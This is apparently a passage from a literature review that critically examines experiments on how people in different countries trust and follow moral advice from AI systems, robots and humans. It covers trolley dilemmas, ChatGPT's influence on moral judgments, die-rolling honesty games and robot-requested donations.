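The result for instrumental harm suggests that people outside Britain also distrust utilitarian advice, and that they do so in real dilemmas as well as invented ones. But the leaders differed in their policies as well as their principles, so someone who distrusted a leader for wanting to reopen schools may simply have wanted the schools to stay closed. The three dilemmas also involve very different harms. An older patient may die if a ventilator goes to a younger one, whereas a compulsory tracking device invades privacy.

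The result for impartial beneficence is the opposite of what Myers and Everett found for moral advisers, but both can be true if people want more impartiality from leaders than from friends. When an AI adviser answers a question about someone's mother, its role is probably more like a friend's than a leader's.

Participants in the voting task could have voted for the leader who wanted to share medicine with the whole world without trusting that leader more in general. Such a leader may seem especially likely to pass money on to an international children's charity. The self-report measure does not have this problem, and it gave the same result.

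The result is an average over 22 countries, so it could hide disagreement about what people owe to foreigners. *Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of students in 41 cultural groups. The groups agreed on most of the moral hierarchy, with family at the top and murderers at the bottom. But only 21 of the 41 placed foreign citizens and political opponents above coral reefs and old-growth forests.

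These rankings came from students and did not measure reactions to advice, but they suggest where a reversal might occur. Advice to look after one's mother would probably be welcome almost everywhere. Advice to give one's savings to strangers abroad, because their interests count equally, could be well received in one country and badly received in another. An experiment that combined the two cases into one score for impartial beneficence could hide this difference.

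### AI and human experts in India and the OECD

A comparison between India and the OECD did find a reversal, although it concerned the source of the advice rather than its framing. Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues (2023) recruited 351 people from OECD countries and 302 from India for *From OECD to India*. About 73% of the OECD group came from Europe and 23% from North America.

Participants played the operator of a drone system, either rescuing people or defending them against a terrorist attack. They had 30 seconds to choose among three options. A human expert advised them in one mission and an AI expert in another. In some versions, the expert made the decision, and participants could only step in to change it.

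The choice was between helping the most people on average and having the best chance of helping anyone at all. For example, a 50% chance of saving ten people saves five on average, while a 90% chance of saving four saves only 3.6 but fails less often. Each expert recommended each kind of option half the time. This made the comparison between human and AI experts fair, but it also means the trust ratings cannot show which kind of recommendation people preferred.

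Agrawal and colleagues measured capacity trust, the belief that an adviser is capable and reliable, and moral trust, the belief that it is sincere and ethical. The scores below come from their statistical model and are not adjusted for participants' characteristics.

| Kind of trust | India: AI / human | OECD: AI / human |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity trust | 5.22 / 5.46 | 5.66 / 5.14 |
| Moral trust | 4.99 / 5.64 | 4.35 / 4.98 |

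Indians thought the human expert more capable, while people in the OECD group thought the AI more capable. But both groups had more moral trust in the human, by 0.65 points in India and 0.63 in the OECD group. Moral trust is more relevant to deciding whether to take ethical advice, so the study gives little reason to think that Indians and Westerners differ in whether they would prefer such advice from a human.

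It is also unclear whether nationality caused the reversal in capacity trust, because the two groups differed in other ways. The Indian participants were older than the OECD group (35 against 25 on average), fewer of them were women (24% against 58%), and more had studied mathematics (81% against 36%). They also felt more at ease with technology and scored higher on a scale of utilitarian attitudes. The researchers recruited the Indian participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the OECD group through Prolific, online marketplaces with different pools of workers.

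Agrawal and colleagues adjusted for many of these characteristics, and the reversal stayed exactly the same size, but adjustments of this sort could hardly have affected it. Everyone rated both experts, and in the model, age, for instance, could raise or lower a person's trust in both equally but could not change which one the person preferred. If older men with mathematical training tend to prefer human experts in every country, the model would still attribute their preference to India.

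The difference in trust also had little effect on what people did. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, participants in both groups followed the human and the AI to much the same extent. The groups differed more over blame. People in the OECD group were reluctant to hold an AI adviser, its programmer or its producer responsible for the outcome, while Indians held all three highly responsible.

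In the drone task, Indians gave the AI higher moral trust than the OECD group did, but they also gave the human expert higher moral trust, by about the same margin. They may have trusted both experts more, or they may just have given higher ratings. Comparing each person's rating of the AI with the same person's rating of the human avoids this problem, and by that measure Indians were no more favorable to the AI than the OECD group was. These results do not fit easily with the common view that Asians accept machines more readily than Westerners do. *Cultural differences in people's reactions and applications of robots* argues that they may, and offers history, religion and exposure to the technology as possible explanations.

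Comparisons of trust in AI and humans also depend on which humans people have in mind. Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026), in *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, compared trust in AI with trust in different groups of people in China and the United States. In both countries, people trusted AI less than those close to them and more than distant others. The study was not about moral advice, but it shows why saying that people trust humans more than AI can mislead. If people in one country imagine a "human adviser" as a respected elder and people in another imagine someone on a helpline, they will seem to disagree about AI because they are thinking of different humans.

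### A chatbot experiment in China

Zhang and Zhao (2026; covered by PsyPost) tested AI moral advice on participants in China. Each participant read a randomly assigned dilemma that involved either harm without danger of death or a matter of life and death. A chatbot then gave a reply that the researchers had written in advance. The reply either accepted a trade-off for utilitarian reasons or followed a rule and refused to cause harm, and the chatbot's conversational style also varied. Participants rated the chatbot's competence, benevolence, integrity, and apparent capacity for moral action and moral emotion.

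People's responses depended on how well the tone, the type of advice and the severity of the case fitted together. No particular style or kind of reasoning guaranteed trust.

An experiment in one country can't show a difference between countries, and this sample was a young, urban and educated online panel, but the result still complicates any comparison that uses a single dilemma. People may judge the same case more serious in one country than in another. Moving abroad for work and leaving a widowed father behind could be seen as an ordinary career decision in one place and a serious breach of duty in another. If people everywhere preferred trade-offs in minor cases and firm rules in serious ones, they would still respond differently to the same advice about the father. A researcher could mistake this for a difference in how much they value rules. Asking participants how serious they think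 each case is would help separate differences in perceived seriousness from differences in how much people value rules.

### Samples and translation

Online recruitment can make countries look more different or more alike than they are. The drone study probably exaggerated the differences, because its Indian and OECD groups differed so much in age, sex and education. Everett and Colombatto did better by recruiting samples broadly representative of each country in age and gender. But people who answer online surveys are unusual in other ways, and probably more so where fewer people have good internet access. A young graduate in Delhi may have more in common with one in Copenhagen than with a farmer in Bihar. Samples made up mostly of young graduates would understate how much countries differ.

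Relying on volunteers can also make countries harder to compare, because the kind of person who volunteers may differ from one country to another. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), visitors to a website decided whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, and they could repeat sessions or leave partway through. Such a site can reach far more places than a paid panel, but its visitors are people who enjoy this sort of puzzle.

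Bago and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated well-known trolley experiments in 45 countries. People everywhere were less willing to accept a sacrifice that required physical force. The original experiments had also found that force matters more when the harm is intended. In Eastern and Southern countries, the evidence for that finding was inconclusive and depended on which participants the researchers excluded. The researchers also found no strong association between individualism or collectivism and people's answers to the dilemmas. This suggests that a country's reputation for collectivism may be a poor guide to which moral advice its people will accept.

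Researchers usually check translated questions by back-translation, in which a second translator puts the questions back into the original language and the researchers compare the two versions. Awad and colleagues did this for nine languages. Back-translation catches mistakes, but a word can be translated back correctly and still have different associations for people who read it in the other language.

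"Trust" can mean confidence in someone's capability or in their sincerity and ethics. In the drone study, people in the OECD group trusted the AI more than the human on capability, but less on sincerity and ethics. If researchers asked these people a single question about trust in two languages, one whose word for it suggests reliability and another whose word suggests good character, the answers would reverse between languages even though nobody's opinion of the AI had changed.

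The meaning of trust may vary more widely than these two categories allow. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025) describes a survey that asked 157 people from 25 African countries, all with a professional or educational interest in AI, what trust in AI means to them. The paper treats trust as relational and moral, whereas researchers usually measure it through qualities of the system, such as consistency, reliability and explainability. Most of the respondents had links with workshops on the subject in Namibia and Ghana, so they don't represent Africans in general. But if trust in a machine depends partly on a person's relationship with the people behind it, a question about an unnamed "AI system" leaves out much of what a respondent would want to know.

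Using English everywhere avoids translation but can make non-native speakers' answers more utilitarian, as Costa and colleagues found. Agrawal and colleagues recorded whether English was each participant's native language but did not include that information in their comparison of trust. The Indians' higher utilitarian scores could therefore be partly due to language, although many of the Europeans were probably also reading a foreign language.

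### Two Western theories in many countries

The 12-country study, the 22-country study and the Chinese experiment all compared utilitarian answers with deontological or other non-utilitarian ones. These categories come from Western philosophy and limit the answers participants can choose between, so recruiting in more countries does not add more ethical traditions to the comparison.

In the ventilator dilemma, participants could favour a leader who put the young first or one who gave everyone equal access. Someone with a strong sense of duty to their elders might want to put the old first, but no leader offered that. They would probably choose equal access as the less bad option, and their answer would count as support for a non-utilitarian principle. In the results, it would look the same as the answer of a European who believed that every patient has an equal right to treatment.

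"Non-utilitarian" also covers reasons that conflict with one another. A leader who gives everyone equal access to ventilators and a leader who keeps medicine for the home country both count as non-utilitarian, but only the second favours a particular group. A believer in universal rights might support only the first policy, while someone who thinks rulers have special duties to their own people could support both. Evidence that people distrust utilitarian leaders in one dilemma and trust them in another therefore shows little about which non-utilitarian view they prefer.

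Agreement across countries is just as hard to interpret. Suppose people in all 12 countries had trusted an adviser who said that killing is wrong. Some might have accepted this as a universal rule, others as a commandment from God, and others because a good person would never kill. Their agreement would show that the advice was widely acceptable, which is useful for designing an adviser, but not that deontological reasons work better than religious or virtue-based ones, because participants couldn't choose those.

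To test whether different traditions suit different populations, researchers would need to run an experiment in several countries that, like the one by Kim and colleagues, keeps the verdict the same and varies the reason for it. For instance, they could compare how people in South Korea and Britain respond to rule-based and role-based advice not to cheat.

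## Experiments on whether advice changes moral judgments

People in the 12-country study trusted AI advisers less than human ones, but their judgments still moved towards the AI's advice. Researchers studying these shifts need something to compare them with, and the comparison they choose limits what they can conclude.

Giving opposite advice to different groups can show whether advice affects moral judgments, but not whether both pieces of advice had an effect or only one did. In the footbridge experiment by Krügel and colleagues, 70% of participants approved of pushing the man after an argument in favour and 27% after an argument against, but no group judged the case without advice. If half would have approved without advice, then both arguments changed judgments, but if only 27% would have, then only the argument in favour did.

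Comparing people who receive advice with a group that receives none shows how far each kind of advice shifts moral judgments. Questioning the same people before and after the advice shows who changed their answer, but some people stick to their first answer to seem consistent, and others take the second question as a hint that they should reconsider.

### The adviser's reputation

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl studied machine advice before ChatGPT existed. In *Zombies in the Loop?* (2021), they put Americans in roles such as a recruiter choosing between a friend and a better-qualified stranger. An adviser told them that favouring the friend was either ethically acceptable or unacceptable, without explaining why. In the first of three experiments, with 633 people, 20% favoured the friend when an algorithm had called this unacceptable and 34% when it had called it acceptable. With a human adviser,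 the figures were 23% and 43%. The influence of the two advisers did not differ significantly.

The algorithm in that experiment supposedly imitated impartial human advisers. In the second experiment, participants learned that nobody knew what the algorithm's advice was based on, but it still influenced them. In the third, the adviser was either a convicted criminal or an algorithm that imitated convicts, and participants ignored the criminal but not the algorithm.

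The team's next experiment used ChatGPT, which had given inconsistent answers when the researchers repeatedly asked it for moral advice. *ChatGPT and the influence on moral judgement*, from the Bavarian research institute bidt, reports that 767 participants each judged either the footbridge case or the version in which someone diverts the trolley with a switch. Advice influenced judgments in both cases and reversed the majority in the footbridge case. Knowing that the advice came from ChatGPT made no significant difference.

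Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* reports that 80% of the participants said the advice had not influenced them. To check this, the researchers asked participants what they would have thought without the advice. They told the University of Southern Denmark that the answers still differed depending on the advice given. People who don't notice that advice has influenced them are unlikely to know which part of it did, so asking users whether they prefer rules or consequences can't replace an experiment.

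Landes and colleagues found much the same with everyday problems in Britain. In one of their dilemmas, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then discovers that it would sell for $300 online. In the first study, 189 people considered six such cases, with advice attributed to a philosopher or an AI but all written by GPT-4o. Participants trusted the supposed philosopher more than the AI, but the philosopher had no more influence on their answers. The answers of people who read altruistic advice and those who read egoistic advice differed by 13 to 15 points on a 100-point scale.

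Their second study had 490 people first form an opinion of the adviser by asking it their own questions. The adviser, "AdviceAI", was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to be either very useful or useless. When one person asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, the useless version suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. After two exchanges, participants rated the useless version's advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, and the useful version's at 38.

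Both versions then gave the same sensible-sounding advice on a dilemma that participants had already judged. Judgments changed by 18.5 points on average, with no detectable difference between the versions. After this one reasonable answer, the useless version's rating had largely recovered, to about zero. The size of the change in judgments is probably not typical, because the researchers had picked two dilemmas in which advice worked well in the first study.

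Egoistic advice changed judgments more than altruistic advice did (22 points versus 15), even though participants trusted the adviser less when it gave egoistic advice. People tend to start on the altruistic side of these dilemmas, which leaves them more room to move toward the egoistic side.

### Advice with and without reasons

In the footbridge experiment, which Krügel and colleagues had preregistered, advice with an argument was no more influential than advice without one. *Justification optional*, the version published in 2026, reports the same for advice from the supposed moral advisor, so the result is not limited to machines. The reasons contained in advice may therefore not explain why people follow it even when its source has a poor reputation.

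For their third study, Landes and colleagues recruited 663 people and wrote three versions of the egoistic advice. In the laptop case, one version gave sensible reasons for selling to the highest bidder, such as that an extra $100 would be useful and that the uncle would probably understand. Another recommended the sale and then only restated the facts, to reach a similar length. The third warned, among other things, that aliens might abduct the seller as a reward for being so shrewd.

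| Reasons given for the egoistic option | Average change in judgment (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Good reasons | About 10 points towards the advice |
| No reasons | 7 points towards the advice |
| Absurd reasons | 7 points away from the advice |

The figure for good reasons is calculated from the published averages, and it was not statistically significantly different from the figure for no reasons. Good reasons may still have helped. A rough calculation from the same statistics puts their benefit between −1 and 7 points, and a 7-point benefit would double the effect of the advice.

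Absurd reasons moved people's judgments away from the advice more than good reasons moved them toward it. Judgments were about 14 points further from the advice with absurd reasons than with no reasons. Landes and colleagues had not predicted that people would move away from the advice, and they urge caution about that result, but it fits their view that people defer only to advice that seems good enough.

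Participants' own accounts again matched their behaviour poorly. Those who had read good reasons were more likely to say the advice had made them rethink their answer, but their judgments had not moved significantly further than those of other participants.

Another possibility is that people had already thought of the reasons. They can see for themselves that $300 is better than $200, and that five lives are at stake in the footbridge story, so they can fill in the argument when they hear only the recommendation. Reasons might add more when they contain new information, such as that the uncle has already sold his old laptop because of the promise, but neither experiment tested reasons of that kind.

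### Deontological and utilitarian advice

The experiments in *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) come closer to comparing ethical traditions. Wolff ran four studies in German. ChatGPT wrote all of the advice, which included reasons and was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. In the first study, 1,168 participants, mostly students, chose between two actions in a series of dilemmas. The second gave 754 participants everyday conflicts between helping someone and pleasing themselves. Both studies included a group that received no advice.

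The table converts the results of Wolff's statistical models into percentages for a typical participant and dilemma.

| Choice | No advice | Kind of advice | Labelled AI | Labelled human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological option (Study 1) | 42% | Deontological | 56% | 57% |
| Deontological option (Study 1) | 42% | Utilitarian | 42% | 44% |
| Egoistic option (Study 2) | 37% | Altruistic | 31% | 27% |
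| Egoistic option (Study 2) | 37% | Egoistic | 50% | 47% |

In the first study, deontological advice shifted choices by about 14 percentage points, while utilitarian advice had almost no effect. People who received no advice were fairly evenly divided, so utilitarian advice appears to have had room to shift choices too.

However, the appeal of moral rules probably does not explain the result. Two of the eight dilemmas in the analysis were not moral. One of these was a choice between a train and a bus, and participants followed the advice about as often there as in the dilemmas about killing. Overall, they followed it about 55% of the time. Because Wolff assigned the direction of the advice at random, chance alone would have produced 50%.

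The weakness of utilitarian advice is also hard to reconcile with the footbridge experiment. Most people reject pushing the man when nobody advises them, but 70% were in favour after reading the recommendation, so many must have changed their minds. That advice included an argument, so the result counts against Wolff's suggestion that arguing for a sacrifice draws attention to the killing and provokes resistance, which a bare recommendation avoids. The results may differ because approving of an act is easier than choosing to do it, or because the samples and dilemmas were different.

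In everyday conflicts, both altruistic and egoistic advice moved participants' choices in the direction advised. Wolff reports that participants followed altruistic advice more often, but that count includes people who would have helped anyway. Compared with no advice, egoistic advice from the AI had, if anything, the larger effect. It raised egoistic choices by about 12 points, while altruistic advice lowered them by about seven.

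In Wolff's third study, 361 people received advice from an AI and a human at the same time. When the two agreed, participants mostly followed them. When they disagreed, the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed mattered more than whether it came from the AI or the human.

In the fourth study, participants made a decision, received advice and decided again. Wolff found that people who had first chosen the utilitarian option were more likely to change their minds, but this result depended heavily on the footbridge dilemma. In that case, 32% of those who had wanted to push the man (ten people) changed their minds after deontological advice, compared with 5% of those who had refused and then received utilitarian advice. In the other sacrificial dilemma, about 13% changed their minds in each direction.

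Wolff also concludes that people who kept their original decision still moved their ratings towards the advice, but the published averages do not show this. The comparison included only participants whose advice contradicted their first choice. Among them, those who received utilitarian advice gave more deontological ratings than those who received deontological advice, as would be expected if most kept their first choice.

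The four studies give some support to the idea that deontological advice is more persuasive in sacrificial dilemmas, as in the 12-country study. But because the two kinds of advice always recommended different actions, the studies do not show that deontological reasons are more persuasive.

### A Russian experiment in which reasons mattered

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result with 165 people in Russia. The study adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which actors give the same wrong answer before the real participant speaks. Participants judged 18 moral dilemmas, and in 12 of them the answers they heard first went against the usual moral view.

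One group heard these answers from six actors on a video call. Another heard them from a supposed AI, which was a set of recordings in a synthetic voice. For a third group, the "AI" added a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm. A control group answered without hearing anyone else's answers.

The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did, and much more than the AI that gave none (a difference of 0.8 standard deviations). Participants also wrote down their answers privately. In the group with human actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with under 3% in either AI group. People apparently went along with the actors to avoid standing out, but sincerely held the views they expressed when they agreed with the AI.

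In interviews afterwards, people who had heard only the AI's answers described it as soulless or badly trained, while those who had also heard its reasons tended to credit it with knowledge of ethics. Reasons may help a strange verdict seem acceptable but do little for one that already does, which might reconcile this experiment with those that found no benefit from reasons. Many people already accept that one may sell a laptop to the highest bidder, so that recommendation needs no defence. But an AI that repeatedly gives answers most people find wrong looks broken unless it explains them.

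The evidence is too weak to overturn the larger experiments. Each group had only about 40 people, and the paper is unclear about essential points. It describes the scripted answers as deontological, yet one of its sample justifications favours the option that saves more lives. It also measures conformity by closeness to "predicted" answers, which reportedly came from the control group. If so, closeness to those answers would indicate independence rather than conformity. The interviews support the researchers' interpretation, but they don't show how the score worked.

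The experiment included the Analysis-Holism Scale, which distinguishes analytic thinkers, who focus on separate objects and the rules that govern them, from holistic thinkers, who pay more attention to context and relationships. The scale might have linked persuasion to culture by showing whether holistic thinkers respond better to role-based reasons. But only eight of the 124 people whom the researchers classified were analytic, so they could not compare the two styles. They also could not attribute the difference in persuasion to Russian culture, because they did not test people in another country.

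### How the choice of tradition could still matter

These results pose a problem for adaptive framing. If a good reason adds only about three points to the effect of a recommendation given without one, a reason from another tradition could make a large difference only if it were much more persuasive than the reasons tested, or if it put people off the advice.

One reply is that ethical traditions matter because they lead to different verdicts. A utilitarian and a deontologist who disagree about the footbridge dilemma can push people toward opposite judgments, and the experiments leave little doubt that verdicts influence people. In the friend-or-stranger experiments, which set loyalty to a friend against impartiality, simply stating that favouring the friend was acceptable changed people's choices, without any mention of what friends owe each other. But an adviser could exploit this influence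 only by adapting its verdict, not its framing.

If the aim is only to avoid rejection, an AI adviser can leave out reasons that many people would find ridiculous and use the same framing for everyone, without finding each user's favourite tradition. Landes and colleagues found that absurd reasons can be worse than none, and an appeal to God's will may sound absurd to an atheist. But a reason from an unfamiliar tradition is far less absurd than a story about alien abduction. In the Russian experiment, giving reasons made the AI more persuasive overall, and some of those reasons cited the principle of double effect, an idea from Catholic theology about the difference between intended and foreseen harm.

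A chatbot could also give advice without a reason and let users supply their own. A Confucian and a Kantian can both accept "keep your promise to your uncle" without agreeing on why. Ordinary chatbot advice may be acceptable to people with different ethical views because it mixes traditions. In four sentences, the altruistic advice about the laptop mentioned the promise, the seller's integrity, the relationship with the uncle and the uncle's happiness. A reader who cared about only one of these would still have found a reason to agree.

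Average results can hide a larger effect of framing. If, compared with bare advice, a reason moved half of the participants six points further towards the advice and the other half six points less far, its average effect would be zero even though it influenced everyone. If the two halves came from different cultures, this pattern would favour adapting the framing to each culture. The experiments on reasons by Krügel and by Landes each covered a single country, so they could not have detected such a cultural difference. Their data might still give some indication of whether participants responded in opposite ways, because a reason that attracts some people and repels others should make judgments more spread out than bare advice does.

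Finally, reasons may matter more in longer conversations. In all of these experiments, participants received fixed advice and could not argue with it. Real users can ask why, raise objections or mention details that change the case, and the adviser then has to defend its verdict. Landes and colleagues note that moral persuasion may be stronger in conversation, citing an experiment in which short exchanges with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that persisted two months later. But evidence can refute the factual claims in a conspiracy theory, and it is less clear what could settle a disagreement about duty to a parent.

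The effect of a reason may also take longer to appear than these experiments allowed. Psychologists who study persuasion distinguish between people who think an argument through and people who rely on a cue, such as an adviser's recommendation. People who think the argument through tend to stay persuaded longer. Someone who kept the laptop for the uncle only because a chatbot said so might change course when a friend disagreed, while someone who had come to see the promise as binding would have a reason to give the friend. Two framings could therefore have the same effect on a judgment made minutes later but different effects on one made a week later.

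## Experiments on whether advice changes behaviour

Participants in these experiments had money or effort at stake, whereas changing an answer to a trolley problem has no consequences for the person answering. In most of the experiments, every adviser recommended the same action but gave a different moral reason for it. These features make the experiments the most direct tests of framing so far. Nearly all come from one group of researchers, mainly at George Mason University and the Colorado School of Mines, who wanted to know whether robots could give effective moral advice and whether Confucian role ethics would help.

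### The die-rolling game

The die-rolling game lets people lie for money without getting caught. In the 2021 experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants threw a virtual die on an outside website and reported the first number they got. Reporting a one paid $0.10, and each higher number paid $0.20 more, up to $0.90 for a five. A six paid nothing. The researchers never saw the throws, but if everyone were honest, only about one participant in six would report a five, so a much larger share is a sign of lying.

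The 199 participants, all in the United States, watched videos in which a small humanoid robot called NAO explained the rules. One group then went straight to the game, while the others first heard a reason not to cheat:

- Rule-based: "cheating to maximize your bonus is morally wrong behavior."
- Virtue-based: "cheating to maximize your bonus will make you a cheater."
- Role-based: "a good MTurk community member would not cheat" for a bonus "at the expense of other MTurkers". (MTurk is Mechanical Turk, where the researchers had recruited them.)

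| Advice | Participants | Claimed the top payout | Estimated share of people without a five who claimed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 35% | 22% |
| Rule-based | 53 | 38% | 25% |
| Virtue-based | 48 | 48% | 38% |
| Role-based | 47 | 43% | 31% |

The estimates in the last column assume that exactly one person in six threw a five. People also lied to avoid getting nothing. By chance, about 33 of the 199 people would have thrown a six, but only 12 reported one.

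All three groups that received advice claimed the top payout more often than the group that received none, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest difference, for virtue-based advice, was 13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −7 to 32.

Kim and colleagues had expected virtue-based advice to work. They cite experiments by Bryan and colleagues (2013), in which people cheated less after reading "Don't be a cheater" than after reading "Don't cheat". Kim and colleagues suggest that such a warning may backfire when it comes from a robot.

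They also saw preliminary evidence in favour of rule-based advice. The distribution of numbers reported in that group did not differ significantly from that of a fair die (p = .11), whereas it did in the virtue-based group (p = .02) and nearly did in the role-based group (p = .06). But the group without advice had a higher p-value on the same test (p = .18) and claimed the top payout least often. Rule-based advice may have done less harm than the other two kinds, but nothing suggests that it helped.

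The experiment was too small to show that advice is useless. With about 50 people per group, it had only around a 60% chance of detecting a difference in top-payout claims even if the advice had made everyone honest. While explaining the rules, the robot also told all participants, including the comparison group, that cheating would leave less money for the next person. The role-based message largely repeated this point, so the experiment could measure only the message's additional effect.

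### Individualism, collectivism and cheating

After the game, participants completed the individualism and collectivism scale. Kim and colleagues had predicted that role-based advice would work better on collectivists because it appeals to the interests of the group. If so, the more collectivist participants who received this advice should have claimed smaller bonuses. They tended to claim larger ones, though the correlation was not statistically significant (r = 0.17, p = .26). Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.44, so a strong relationship in the predicted direction is unlikely.

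The researchers' second prediction also failed. They expected horizontal individualists, who value self-reliance but not status, to especially dislike becoming "a cheater". In the virtue-based group, these participants too tended to claim larger bonuses, though the correlation was not significant (r = 0.25, p = .09).

The prediction that held was that vertical individualists, who want to win, would claim larger bonuses. They did so across the whole sample (r = 0.17, p = .02) and in the virtue-based group (r = 0.28, p = .05). Kim and colleagues conclude that designers should choose ethical frameworks to suit different cultures.

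The correlations do not support that conclusion. Competitive people may cheat more whatever a robot tells them. Choosing the framing to suit competitive people would make sense only if some framings worked better on them than others. The correlation of 0.28 among 48 people is not reliably different from the 0.17 in the whole sample. The order of the tasks is also a problem, because someone who has just lied to get 90 cents may be more willing to agree that "winning is everything".

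### The same advice from a person

The team repeated the game with 663 people. This time it recorded each participant's first throw, so it could tell who had lied, and had either the robot or a human deliver the instructions and the advice.

People cheated less when a human gave them role-based advice than when the human gave no advice (odds ratio 0.38, 95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.95, p = .0465). If a quarter of people cheated without advice, this odds ratio would mean that about 11% cheated with it. The human's rule-based and virtue-based advice had no detectable effect, and neither did any of the robot's advice.

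This is the clearest sign in the honesty experiments that one tradition might work where others fail, but the evidence is weak. The researchers compared three kinds of advice with no advice, for both a human and a robot adviser. Six independent tests would produce at least one p-value below .05 about a quarter of the time even if no advice worked. The researchers also analysed the human and the robot separately, and a significant result for one but not the other does not establish that the two differ. The same problem applies to comparing role-based with rule-based advice from the human.

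If the difference is real, its cause is unclear. An appeal to what good members of a community do might be unconvincing from a machine that cannot belong to one, but the human in the video was a research assistant who was not speaking as a fellow MTurk worker either.

*Can robot advisers encourage honesty?* (Kim, Wen and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same team, reports three studies in which none of the three kinds of advice from a robot deterred cheating. Introducing the robot as capable of moral thought did not help. Participants who saw more moral capacity in the robot were more likely to cheat. The researchers attribute this to reactance, resistance to a perceived attempt to restrict one's freedom.

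Reactance may be less of a problem for chatbots, because their users usually ask for advice. In the die-rolling experiments, the robot gave unrequested advice about whether to cheat, which could reasonably have offended an honest person.

### Advice to be honest and advice to lie

Written advice from an AI has also failed to make people more honest, although it can make them less honest. In the die-rolling experiment in *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), people who received no advice reported an average roll of 4.22. Honest reports would average about 3.5, so advice promoting honesty could have lowered the average considerably. People who read such advice from an AI still reported an average of 4.22. Those who read AI-generated advice promoting dishonesty reported 4.99, which is 18% higher.

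When participants did not know the source, human-written advice had much the same effect as AI-written advice. A later version of the research, *Corrupted by Algorithms* (2023), concludes that telling people an algorithm wrote the advice does not affect their behaviour, although this disclosure is commonly proposed as a way to reduce the risks.

This makes it less likely that the robot's advice failed just because it came from a robot. People already know that lying for money is wrong, so they learn nothing new from a reminder, whatever tradition it comes from. Advice to lie gives them an excuse for something they may already want to do. The verdict therefore mattered here, as it did in the experiments on moral judgment. Recommending cheating would influence people more than giving them a better reason not to cheat.

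### Donations after rule-based and role-based advice

Role-based advice did better when a robot asked for generosity. In *The impact of different ethical frameworks underlying a robot's advice* (Kim, Wen and colleagues, 2023), undergraduates at George Mason University spent about 15 minutes copying handwritten invoices into a computer, and each earned nine tickets for a lottery with $50 gift cards as prizes. They then sat opposite Pepper, a robot with a tablet on its chest, which told them about a charity event for fellow students with money or health problems.

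Pepper told every student that donating tickets was entirely up to them, then gave a reason to donate. In the rule-based version, it said that "every human is obligated to act in accordance with principles of morality" and that one such principle is to help people in need. In the role-based version, it reminded students that they were members of the university community, known as Patriots, and that a friend, or a friend of a friend, might be in need. It added that "your role as their friend requires you to fulfill a moral responsibility". The robot then lowered its head and shut down so that the students could decide in private.

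The median donation was seven tickets after role-based advice and four after rule-based advice, but donations varied widely and the analysis included only 61 students. If one student were picked at random from each group, the student who heard role-based advice would have given more about 62% of the time, counting ties as half. The p-value was .048 on a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference only in the direction the researchers had predicted. A two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about .10.

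The study also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether role-based advice increased donations or rule-based advice reduced them. The researchers take the second possibility seriously because of another unexpected result. They had predicted that students who felt closer to others at the university would give more, but those students gave less (r = −0.29, p = .02). The relationship was strong in the rule-based group (r = −0.61, p = .0003) and absent in the role-based group (r = 0.009).

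Taken at face value, these correlations mean that role-based advice had its greatest advantage among students with strong ties to the group and little or none among those with weak ties, which would support adapting the framing to the user. Chance would not easily explain the difference between the two correlations (p is about .008 on a rough calculation). But the researchers looked at the groups separately only after noticing the overall pattern in a graph, and they asked about closeness after the donation. They suggest that students who had given little may have claimed to feel close to others to restore their self-image. If so, closeness was a result of the decision and would be useless for choosing a framing beforehand.

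### Taking care over a dull task

In *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies for Robot Communication*, Wen, Kim and colleagues tested whether a robot could get people to work more carefully. Across four experiments, 316 American crowdworkers counted every "a", "an" and "the" in two passages. Between the passages, a NAO robot on video either only thanked them or thanked them and gave a reason to be accurate. The norm-based reason was that they were "obligated to provide high quality data" if they accepted payment, and the role-based reason was that "a good paid research participant helps researchers by providing high quality data".

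The researchers expected the rule-based message to work better in such a short encounter because they thought people would need time to reflect on a role. The four experiments differed in when participants answered questions about their attitudes to paid work. The results below are Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if the messages made a difference than if they did not. Values above 3 count as at least moderate evidence of a difference, and values below one third as at least moderate evidence against one.

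| Experiment | Participants | When they completed the questionnaire | Bayes factor for change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | Before the first passage and again just before the second | 0.49 |
| 2 | 48 | Before the first passage and again after the second | 0.30 |
| 3 | 108 | After the second passage | 0.11 |
| 4 | 105 | Just before the second passage | 15.1 |

Only the fourth experiment found an effect on accuracy. People who had heard the role-based message improved more than those who had heard the rule-based one (Bayes factor 7.8) or neither (17.6). Wen and colleagues think the questionnaire helped by making people reflect on their role just before performing it. Participants in the first experiment also completed it at that point, with no clear benefit, but they had already seen it before the first passage. The researchers suggest that this early reminder left less room for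 improvement. The small group sizes, each under 20 people, may also matter.

The questionnaire repeatedly mentioned jobs that people "are paid to do", and the role-based message also called participants "paid". Together they may have worked by reminding participants twice about payment, without prompting any reflection on roles. An adviser could not rely on users filling in a questionnaire between hearing its advice and acting on it.

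Chance could also explain the positive findings. Wen and colleagues ran 16 main analyses, covering accuracy, time spent, attitudes, intentions and how strongly people felt that others expected good work. Two favoured an effect. One was in the second experiment, where attitudes to careful work improved most after the role-based message. None of the four experiments found that either message changed how long people spent on the task. The researchers acknowledge that some of their positive findings may be false.

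### What the role-based messages contain

Three results therefore give role-based advice some support: those from the human adviser in the die-rolling game, the donations, and one of the four counting experiments. Each is fragile, but all three favour role-based advice, so the idea deserves a larger test. That test would first have to establish what the role-based messages add, because in these experiments they did more than mention a role.

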